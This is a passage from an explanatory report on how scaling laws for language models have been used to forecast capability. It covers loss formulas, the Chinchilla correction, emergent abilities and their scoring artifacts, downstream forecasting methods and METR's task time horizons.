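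The scaling curve could even have misled developers. On tests with original source sentences, Ghorbani and colleagues concluded that networks gained nothing from growing beyond a few hundred million parameters. That was a fair reading of their results, but a company that applied it to translation in general would have kept its models small. North Small Translate has 218 billion parameters and uses 25 billion at a time. Size alone doesn't explain the change, since Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, outscored the 744-billion-parameter GLM 5.2 in Cohere's comparison. The newer models were also trained on far more varied text, and they can take in a whole document and follow instructions about tone or terminology.

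In the older experiments, the larger language model added 5.4 BLEU points to the statistical system when there were only 0.4 million words of parallel text, and it still added 1.8 points when there were 386 million. These systems were learning something from ordinary text in one language that they had not learned from parallel text. A forecaster would have had to be bold to conclude from this that a model trained mainly on ordinary text would one day translate better than the specialist systems, and the size of the gain did not indicate when that would happen.

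A scaling curve for one kind of system is therefore safer as a minimum for a field than as a forecast of its best result. If developers can keep improving a method at a known rate, the field should do at least that well, provided someone funds the work and the metric tracks quality. Another method may do better at any time. In translation, that method came from general text prediction, so ability spread from a broad domain into a narrow one. The translation curves provided no evidence that ability would spread in the other direction, and Microsoft's 2018 system could only translate.

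## Text prediction: from lower loss to general capability

The general language models that overtook specialist translators began as text predictors. Scaling up models in other domains has not led to such broad abilities. In January 2020, the researchers who measured the scaling curve for text prediction could forecast how well a larger model would guess the next piece of text, but they had no formula for what it would be able to do.

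### The formulas of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on web pages that Reddit users had recommended. They split the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and used between 22 million and 23 billion of them. The loss followed a pure power law in each input, as long as the others were plentiful:

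loss = (8.8×10^13 / N)^0.076

loss = (5.4×10^13 / D)^0.095

loss = (3.1×10^8 / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. C is compute, used as efficiently as possible and measured in petaflop/s-days (about 10^20 arithmetic operations each). A tenfold increase in parameters cuts the loss by 16%, in data by 20%, and in compute by 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

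The curves were shallow but very regular, and some held over more than six orders of magnitude. The network's shape hardly affected the loss. As models trained only on the web pages improved on that kind of text, they also improved on books and Wikipedia articles, and the gap in loss stayed nearly constant. Within text at least, progress on one kind of material carried over to others.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that larger models would keep getting better at prediction. They left open whether lower loss would improve performance on useful language tasks, and admitted that without a theory it was hard to know when to trust the laws. They also estimated that the compute and data laws, like those for images and video, would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. OpenAI's GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days that same year, so developers were close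 to the estimated point where the two laws could not both hold.

### A wrong recommendation from a good fit

The laws also implied how to divide a compute budget. The best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27, so the team suggested that "big models may be more important than big data". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd, since loss falls more steeply with data than with model size. The team favored larger models because they learn more from each token. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and another model had 530 billion, yet all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

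Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula with a floor:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

| | 2020 law | 2022 law |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for model size | 0.076 | 0.34 |
| Exponent for data | 0.095 | 0.28 |
| Exponent for compute | 0.05 | about 0.15 |
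| Floor | none | 1.69 |
| Growth in best model size for 10 times the compute | 5.5 times | about 3 times |
| Growth in best amount of data | 1.8 times | about 3 times |

The 2022 exponents look much steeper mainly because they describe only the loss above the floor, as *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) explains for compute. The disagreement over the budget was real, and Hoffmann and colleagues tested it by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

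Researchers still disagree about what went wrong in 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the adjustments to a network as training goes on. The 2020 team used one long schedule for every run, so its mid-run readings made short training look worse than it was. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, mostly blamed how the team counted parameters. It left out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song applied Hoffmann's 2022 law to models as small as those of 2020 and left out the embeddings, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78 for the best model size, close to the original 0.73. In their own small experiments, the schedule made little difference.

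*Logarithmic-time Schedules* describes another reconciliation, which combined a change in how compute was counted with two changes in training settings. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced a version of the 2020 result by copying its batch size, schedule and way of counting parameters. There is therefore good evidence that the counting error was a cause, though probably not the only one.

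Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embeddings because this "produces significantly cleaner scaling laws", but it also made their advice on model size worse. Their own results help to explain why nobody noticed. A model anywhere between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needed at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Because model size matters so little near the optimum, a formula can predict the loss well and still put the optimum in the wrong place, and that error grows as developers extend the formula to larger budgets.

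The correction also contained a mistake: the program that fitted its formula had stopped too early. The resulting constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20, and the error margins were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. Their fit gave about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods in the 2022 paper. The form of the equation is still in dispute. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative whose recommended ratio of data to parameters differs a hundredfold from Chinchilla's at the largest current budgets.

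### Why text might be different

If the skills theory of Michaud and colleagues is right, training on text produced such general systems because predicting text takes so many skills. Most reasoning tasks can be written down, and the assumption that other domains behave the same way is more likely to hold when the training data already include parts of those domains.

This advantage comes from the breadth of the text more than from prediction itself. Amodei told Patel that GPT-1 had learned from a narrow collection of fiction, and that getting better at fiction did not help much with other tasks. Generalisation began only with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on a broad sample of the web. GPT-2 could roughly continue a list of house sizes and prices, in effect fitting a line without having been taught to. This is one participant's recollection, and GPT-2 was also larger than GPT-1, so the comparison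 doesn't isolate the effect of breadth.

### GPT-3 and the first broad test

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether scale would bring abilities as well as lower loss. Until then, developers had usually adapted a language model to each new task by training it further on thousands of examples. The OpenAI team did not change GPT-3's parameters for each task. In few-shot tests, they put 10 to 100 worked examples in the prompt before a new question, and in zero-shot tests they gave only an instruction.

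"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports results for eight models, with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, on more than two dozen datasets and some new tasks, such as unscrambling words and using an invented word in a sentence. Performance rose fairly smoothly with size on most of them. The gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often widened too, which suggests that larger models were better at learning from examples. GPT-3, the largest, answered 71.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, without looking anything up. It beat models that were trained specifically for the test and also couldn't look things up. On Natural Questions, a similar test, GPT-2 had answered 4% of the questions correctly, and GPT-3 reached 29.9% with 64 examples.

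GPT-3's results were uneven. It struggled to judge whether one sentence followed from another and did poorly on some reading-comprehension tests. On MMLU it scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for guessing and about 90% for experts. Some test questions had appeared on the web pages it was trained on, though Brown and colleagues found this made little difference to its scores on most datasets.

Even so, GPT-3's results were much better evidence for generality than the parallel curves for speech, images and translation. Those curves came from separate models, while GPT-3 was a single model that did many tasks nobody had trained it for. The team had also said in advance that it expected the ability to learn from a prompt to improve with scale as smoothly as the loss did, but it had not forecast which tasks GPT-3 would manage.

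Chinchilla provided a second test, because it used the same compute as Gopher and differed mainly in how its developers divided that compute between model size and training data. It did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and on 58 of 62 tasks from another collection. Using the formula refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, Gopher's loss was about 2.00 and Chinchilla's 1.97. A drop of just over 1% therefore came with a broad gain in ability, although Chinchilla's unprompted text was about as toxic as Gopher's. The gain was also larger than forecasters had expected. In 2021, a group of 73 forecasters predicted that the best MMLU score would reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that in March 2022.

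### The scaling hypothesis

The writer Gwern Branwen drew the boldest conclusion from GPT-3. His essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) argues that intelligence is mostly what simple networks learn when developers give them enough varied experience and compute. Amodei's 2017 memo makes a similar argument. The essay is useful mainly for explaining why predicting text should produce real skills.

A small network can lower its loss on addition by memorising common sums, which is easier than learning to add. But the web contains far too many sums to memorise. As the text and the network grow, a table of answers takes up more room, while a method for adding stays the same size. Eventually, calculating sums is the way to predict them that takes the least room. Branwen applied the same reasoning to learning. If the text contains endless small variations on a task, a general procedure for picking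 up the pattern takes less room than a separate solution for each one.

The argument explains why broad data and large models might work together, and it is consistent with how GPT-3 learned from prompts, but it doesn't predict when particular skills will appear. A network acquires a skill only when the skill reduces loss enough to justify the capacity it uses, and nobody knew that threshold for any skill of interest. For a skill that is rare in text, the threshold could lie beyond any affordable budget. The essay raises but does not answer the question of how anyone could predict which ability would appear when.

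Branwen admitted that GPT-3 had surprised him. He had expected returns to fade at around 100 billion parameters, and he wrote that nothing in the ordinary benchmark scores would have led anyone to expect the range of things GPT-3 could write. He was right that much larger models would be affordable and useful, but he wrongly thought it unlikely that many organisations would change course, "much less kick off an 'arms race'".

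### From loss to the length of a convincing text

To predict when AI will reach human level from loss curves, we need to know what loss corresponds to human-level work. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed a way to find that loss in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. Their institute, Epoch AI, calls the method the Direct Approach. Its central premise is that if nobody can tell a model's work from an expert's, the model is at least as competent as the expert.

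Their method starts from the gap between a model's loss and the floor. In theory, this gap measures how much evidence each token gives, on average, that a machine wrote the text. Imagine a judge who begins undecided and adds up this evidence token by token. To become 90% confident, the judge needs on average about

tokens = 1.76 × slowdown / (loss − floor)

The slowdown is 1 for an ideal judge who knows the exact probabilities of both human and machine text. People miss most of the clues, so their slowdown is higher. The main consequence, according to *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, is that halving the gap doubles the time a judge needs.

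With the original 2022 constants, Chinchilla's loss is about 0.23 above the floor, so an ideal judge would detect it after about 8 tokens. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a median slowdown of 53, so a human judge would need about 400 tokens, or 300 words. To set how long a model must go undetected, Epoch AI chose automated science as its goal and used the length of a research paper, about 5,600 tokens, as an anchor for a wide range of possible thresholds. With a threshold of exactly 5,600 tokens and a slowdown of 53, a model's loss would have to be within 0.017 of the floor.

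The scaling law then converts the gap into compute. With the original constants, the requirement is about 10^31 operations, roughly a million times the largest training run of 2023. Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected the constants, which lowers the requirement to about 2×10^29, some seventy times less. The forecast depends most on the floor, which scaling experiments determine least precisely. The two fits' estimates of it differ by 0.12, seven times the gap the model is supposed to reach.

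In the last step, Epoch AI projected spending, hardware and algorithms to estimate when developers could afford the required compute. This gave a median date of 2029 for AI as transformative as the industrial revolution, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 10% chance of a date after 2084. Other accounts of the model give different medians, with 2033 in Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* and 2036 in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. The latter also replaced some of Epoch AI's inputs with those of experts from a forecasting tournament, which moved the median to 2052. Inputs from the tournament's superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, moved it to 2065 and implied a 53% chance of such AI by 2070. When asked directly, the same superforecasters put that chance below 4%. Either they had not worked out what their own views implied, or they did not believe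 the model.

There are good reasons to doubt the forecast. The slowdown estimate came from a poll of Epoch AI's staff, though Barnett and Besiroglu described an experiment that could measure it. The scaling law describes internet text rather than scientific writing. At the paper-length threshold, an ideal judge would still identify the model's text within about 105 tokens, so text that passes a human reader could contain serious errors the reader missed. Science also involves running experiments, not just writing them up. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett acknowledged this simplification and said that the framework would most likely be useless for forecasting.

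The method is easier to defend as an upper limit on the compute needed, because a model may become useful long before it can pass for a person. Chess programs, for example, beat experts who can recognise their play as inhuman. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) stresses that the limit is conditional on the scaling law continuing and is not a forecast of when the technology will arrive. The limit holds only if the curve continues for many more orders of magnitude and the premise about competence is true.

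### The sceptics' case, two years on

By mid-2024, sceptics had a strong reply to both arguments. Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text, but no law describes what it can do, which is what users care about. If models mainly learn tasks that appear in their training text, they will stop gaining new abilities once the text contains no new tasks. Developers were already using most of the good text they could get. Transcribing all of YouTube would add fewer tokens than the 15 trillion used to train Meta's Llama 3, and much of that would be unusable. A trend can also end without warning. Processor clock speeds and airliner speeds rose for decades, then levelled off when further gains stopped being worth the cost.

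The sceptics gave scaling alone virtually no chance of producing general AI. They thought developers might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none. They expected companies to favour smaller models trained for longer, and total training compute to keep growing for a while. They accepted that models might improve by practising on problems with checkable answers, perhaps in programming, but expected this to remain the exception.

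They were right about compute, which has kept growing. The record on model size is mixed. Cohere's 2026 translation model has more parameters than GPT-3 but uses only a seventh as many as GPT-3 at a time, and leading companies mostly keep their models' sizes secret. The claim about scaling alone has not been cleanly tested, because developers soon stopped relying only on text prediction. The suggestion that progress might already be nearly over was wrong. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has climbed faster since reasoning models arrived in September 2024.

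The warning about practice also looks weaker now, though part of it still holds. The sceptics gave translation as an example of a task too open-ended for a system to keep improving indefinitely through its own practice. Cohere's translator has since improved partly through such practice, but only where the automatic judge graded its translations reliably.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

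In late 2024, news reports described disappointing gains from larger runs of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Loss could still have been falling as the 2020 line predicted. With a compute exponent of 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute removes 11% of the remaining loss and costs ten times as much as the last, so a developer could follow that line exactly and still find the next increase poor value. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened or the trend broke, because they do not have loss figures from the largest runs. In early 2026, Amodei told Patel that pretraining was still giving Anthropic gains, but he has an obvious interest in saying so.

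Meanwhile, developers put more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer and assign the reward. Models trained this way learned to reason longer before answering, which uses more compute for each question.

Amodei described the gains from this training as log-linear. Scores in mathematics contests rose by a roughly constant amount each time the length of training was multiplied by a given factor, and he reported the same pattern on a wide variety of other tasks. This trend has to end when scores reach their maximum, and it measures success on chosen tasks rather than prediction of everything people write. Patel objected that no public scaling law existed for reinforcement learning, and that companies were building special exercises to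 teach models to use office software. He suggested that a model that needs separate training for each program may lack the general ability to learn that people have.

Amodei replied that the exercises had the same purpose as the varied text used to train GPT-2. Training had begun with mathematics contests, moved on to code and was now spreading to many other tasks, and he expected breadth to bring generalisation again. He said skills were already carrying over from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. He was less sure how far this would go, and gave planning a mission to Mars and writing a novel as examples of work that is hard to verify. Outsiders could check the comparable claim about text against published results from eight sizes of GPT-3, but much of the case for reinforcement learning still rests on what developers say about their own models.

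The original curve predicted loss accurately, and GPT-3's loss continued along it well beyond the models of January 2020. The later correction changed how developers should allocate their compute, but adding more was still expected to help. The wider inference from loss to ability also held up better than similar inferences in speech, images or translation. But since 2024, that curve alone has been a poor guide to what the best systems can do, because their developers also train them towards other goals and use more compute to produce each answer.

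Amodei counts all this as one hypothesis because his memo had allowed for both kinds of training, and on that reading scaling has been vindicated twice. Yet nobody could have used the 2020 formulas to predict the gains from reinforcement learning. A forecaster who expects a new curve to take over whenever an old one becomes too expensive is betting on researchers' inventiveness, which no scaling law measures. The newer methods also haven't closed the gap between test scores and ordinary work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

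## From loss to particular abilities: jumps, bends and failed predictions

Someone who could forecast a language model's loss exactly still wouldn't know whether the model could add two three-digit numbers. Loss is an average over every kind of text, and arithmetic makes up very little of it. In 2022, researchers drew attention to abilities that small models seemed to lack entirely and large ones had, with little in between. If such jumps are common, a loss curve is little help in predicting what the next model will be able to do.

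### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collects dozens of examples from earlier work. On a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

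A flat line could also mislead people. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on one version of Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that the cause was the model's design or training, and suggested trying a different design at a similar size. Google's later model PaLM, which had the same basic design and 540 billion parameters, beat chance.

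The size at which an ability appeared also depended on the model family. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and a LaMDA model with 137 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggested that PaLM benefited from better training data and design changes. The figure of 13 billion parameters is therefore specific to GPT-3 and a poor measure of how hard addition is.

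### Jumps that come from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that harsh scoring creates many of these jumps. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is about p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number wrong |
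|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.006 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.2 |

The average number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the chance of a perfect answer stays near zero and then climbs quickly. On a test of 100 such questions, the model in the first row would more likely than not score zero, even though it gets most of the tokens right.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. As the models got larger, performance jumped when only perfect answers got credit, but improved gradually when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens. With a larger set of questions, even the smallest model produced perfect answers more often than chance.

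They also examined emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules, which gave credit only for matching the expected answer exactly or for ranking the correct option first. Finally, they created jumps on purpose in a family of image classifiers. The classifiers improved smoothly with size, but seemed to gain an ability suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

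This is good evidence that scoring produces some jumps, and scoring probably explains most of the jump in arithmetic. But four model sizes are too few to establish that a curve is smooth, and real errors are not independent. Schaeffer and colleagues said that some emergent abilities might be real while others came from the metric.

### What the reply leaves open

Users often need the whole answer to be right. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports Wei's argument that for abilities like arithmetic, only the right answer matters. Similarly, a bank transfer with nine of the ten digits of the account number correct fails or goes to the wrong person. In such cases, the jump in usefulness is real even if the underlying skill grew gradually.

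The reply suggests a way to forecast the jump. A researcher could measure accuracy per token in small models, extend that smoother curve and calculate the chance of a perfect answer from it. But a small error in the forecast of accuracy per token can produce a large error in the forecast of perfect answers. For an answer of 100 tokens, an accuracy of 0.95 per token gives a perfect answer less than 1% of the time, 0.98 gives 13%, and 0.99 gives 37%. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on six emergent tasks improved before the scores did, but this didn't help them predict when the scores would jump.

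Multiple-choice scores pose a different problem because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this as the reason such scores are hard to predict. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 2% to 6% in a larger model. If the most probable wrong option rises from 3% to 5%, the larger model gets the question right, but if it rises to 7%, the model still gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options too.

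Some jumps may also reflect sudden changes inside the model. Alex Tamkin, then at Anthropic, told Quanta that the literature still contained jumps even with continuous metrics and answers that took only one step. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) gives more direct evidence. The researchers intervened on a few attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that select which earlier tokens to use, and drew out abilities earlier in training than they would have appeared naturally. The timing was partly random and varied with the network's random starting values. If so, two training runs with the same recipe can gain an ability at different times, and a forecast could at best give a range of times.

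That experiment followed models during training, so it doesn't prove that abilities jump between fully trained models of different sizes. But it fits the skills theory of Michaud and colleagues, in which many abrupt gains add up to a smooth loss curve.

### A power law with bends in it

Caballero and colleagues, whose experiment with four-digit addition appeared earlier, treat a jump as a break between two power laws. With one break, their formula is

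error = a + b·n^(−c)·(1 + (n/d)^(1/f))^(−g·f)

Here n is the amount of data, model size or compute, a is the floor, and b sets the height of the curve. The break is at n = d. Well below it, the expression in brackets is close to 1, so the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent c. Well above it, the exponent is c + g. If c + g is negative, the error rises after the break. The smaller f is, the sharper the bend. Each further break multiplies the power-law term by another bracket of the same kind.

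For example, let a = 0, b = 90%, c = 0, g = 1, d = 1,000 and f = 0.1. The error stays within a hundredth of a percentage point of 90% up to n = 500, then falls to 84% at n = 1,000, 45% at 2,000 and 9% at 10,000. A researcher whose largest run was at n = 500 could not tell this system from one that never learns.

Caballero and colleagues compared their formula with four simpler ones by fitting each to smaller runs and predicting larger ones. Theirs was the most accurate on 50 of 72 image tasks and 15 of 20 language tasks, while the best of the others was most accurate on 10 and 2. With enough breaks, the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit would have meant little without these held-out runs. In most of the tests, however, the fitted data already covered the region around a break, so the results show that the formula is good at continuing a bend that has begun.

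The method still cannot predict a sharp bend well beyond the data, as the addition experiment showed. Caballero and colleagues also noted that companies that can afford larger runs have more points to fit, so they may be able to predict further ahead than universities can.

### Forecasts made in advance

The best-known advance forecasts are OpenAI's for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a prediction of the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results from that run, and was accurate.

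The team also forecast how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. For each problem, the pass rate is the share of attempts that produce a working program. Using models with at most a thousandth of the compute, OpenAI fitted

average of −log(pass rate) = a·C^(−k)

where C is compute and a and k are constants. Schaeffer and colleagues' calculation leads to the same shape. If a model's loss on each token of an answer follows a power law with no floor, so does the negative logarithm of its chance of getting every token right.

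OpenAI recorded these forecasts before training ended and sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were close for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Because very low pass rates are hard to measure, the team used only problems that every model could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. It also left out the 15 hardest. The forecasts therefore covered how much more reliably GPT-4 would solve problems that small models could sometimes solve, not whether it would gain abilities they lacked. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities were still hard to predict. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth, but the company published no advance forecast of that improvement.

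Later teams often forecast test accuracy in two stages. They first predicted a model's loss on the correct answers, then converted that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, which is flat near the accuracy of random guessing, steep in the middle and flat again near the maximum. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta did this for its largest Llama 3 model on ARC Challenge, a test of school-level science questions. For the second stage, Meta added results from its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small runs in the first stage, so it already knew much of the curve from loss to accuracy.

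Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, reduced the compute the method needs. They trained 16 small models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, to predict the performance of two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The small models took about 1% of the compute used for the two larger ones. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the middle stage by fitting a power law directly to the negative logarithm of accuracy, after adjusting accuracy for guessing, in models with up to 17 billion parameters.

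| Forecast | Compute relative to the largest small run | Result | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, programming problems | At least 1,000 times | Close, except on the easiest group | Left out the 15 hardest problems |
| Llama 3, science questions | 3,800 times | Slightly too low | One benchmark |
| Bhagia and colleagues, eight tasks | About 80 and 200 times | Off by 4 points on average | Left out two noisy tasks |
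| Krajewski and colleagues, twelve tasks | Up to 6.7 times | Off by 2 points on average | Left out runs within 5 points of guessing |

These successes count against the view that abilities are unpredictable. But in every case the forecasters had models that could already do some of the task. Bhagia and colleagues had each model rate the full text of every possible answer so that their small models would give useful results. Models cannot reliably choose between options labelled A to D until they have several billion parameters, so testing the small models in that format would have yielded almost no information.

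Some predictions were also much further off than the averages suggest. Bhagia and colleagues' predictions were within 2 points on four tasks, including MMLU, but about 17% too low on ARC Challenge. They found that when a small model's loss on a task fluctuated a lot near the end of training, the prediction for the larger model tended to be worse.

The two teams disagree about whether the middle stage helps. When Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict accuracy directly from model size and data, their average error was over 30 points. Krajewski and colleagues found that direct prediction worked better, because each stage adds its own errors. But they extrapolated much less far, so their result doesn't show which method is better for a jump of a hundredfold or more. They also tried Caballero and colleagues' formula with one break. It did slightly worse on average than the simple power law, though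 each did better on six of the twelve benchmarks.

### How often an ability follows the loss

Successful forecasts are more likely to become well known than failed ones, so a count across many tasks is a better guide to how often the method works. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. On only 18 of them, or 39%, did performance improve along a straight line as loss fell, when both were plotted on suitable scales. On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to show a clear pattern or had no trend.

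The 39% comes from a strict standard, which counts a jump as a failure even if an S-shaped curve could describe it. That standard makes sense for forecasting, because such a curve is hard to extend from its flat part. The sample covers only the tasks and models of one earlier project, and a different selection could give a quite different percentage.

The choice of data for measuring loss could reverse a conclusion about which training data was better. One group of models was trained on C4 and another on RedPajama, both collections of web text. On a test of conversational question answering, RedPajama looked better when the researchers measured loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code. The models and their test scores were the same in both comparisons.

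Small differences in method also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research projects had both used, and found clearly different trends on three. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, followed a clean trend in one project but rose and fell in the other, which offered fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one project because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. A researcher who saw only one project could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about either task.

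A 2026 review of small-scale experiments, by Lourie and colleagues, describes research showing that models with the same loss have similar abilities if they learned from the same data, even when their size and design differ. The earlier reversals fit this finding, because they came from comparing models with different training data. It also limits long-range forecasts, because developers usually change their data between model generations.

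Some new methods use more information than the average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict task scores from the losses on individual tokens, and reports a 44% improvement over a standard S-shaped formula across 66 tasks. This supports the idea that averaging discards useful information. But a predictor that learns from past curves may do badly on an ability whose curve is unlike any of them.

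Forecasts of an average score can be very accurate. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), a two-stage method predicted an average score of 0.384 on 22 tasks, and the model scored 0.387. The method made separate predictions for 17 of the tasks and scaled up the result to cover all 22. Errors on separate tasks partly cancel in an average, so this accuracy does not carry over to each task. A developer worried about one ability needs a forecast for that ability.

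Most of these tests also use fairly easy questions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that earlier methods had not been tried on graduate-level science or olympiad programming, where a small model may give no useful signal. Training after pretraining weakens the link further because, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes, it can shift test performance substantially without any change in pretraining compute.

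## Software tasks: from coding time horizons to general autonomy

Even a correct forecast of a benchmark score doesn't show an employer how much work a model could take over. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a measure in more familiar units, the time a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. People often use its chart of this measure against release dates to argue that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. The AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario of very fast progress, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. But most of the tasks come from software engineering, so a conclusion about general capability needs as much extra support as the ones people once drew from results on speech or photographs.

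### Difficulty in human hours

METR tests AI agents, which are language models that use tools and work through many steps on their own. The tests include more than 200 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. To time most of them, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to work as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates the time.

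Each agent attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The average slope METR found in its 2025 data corresponds to a b of about 0.87, which means that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, the curve gives:

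| Time a person needs | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The same agent has an 80% horizon of only 24 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several misreadings of the metric. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. The agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. The people METR times start with no prior context, like a new hire, so an employee who knew the code could finish many "two-hour" tasks sooner.

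### Seven months, then less than four

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. They also found a trend over time, rather than a scaling curve, in which the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace in 2024.

In January 2026 METR revised its tasks and estimated the horizons of 14 models again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives the results:

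| | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks that METR timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

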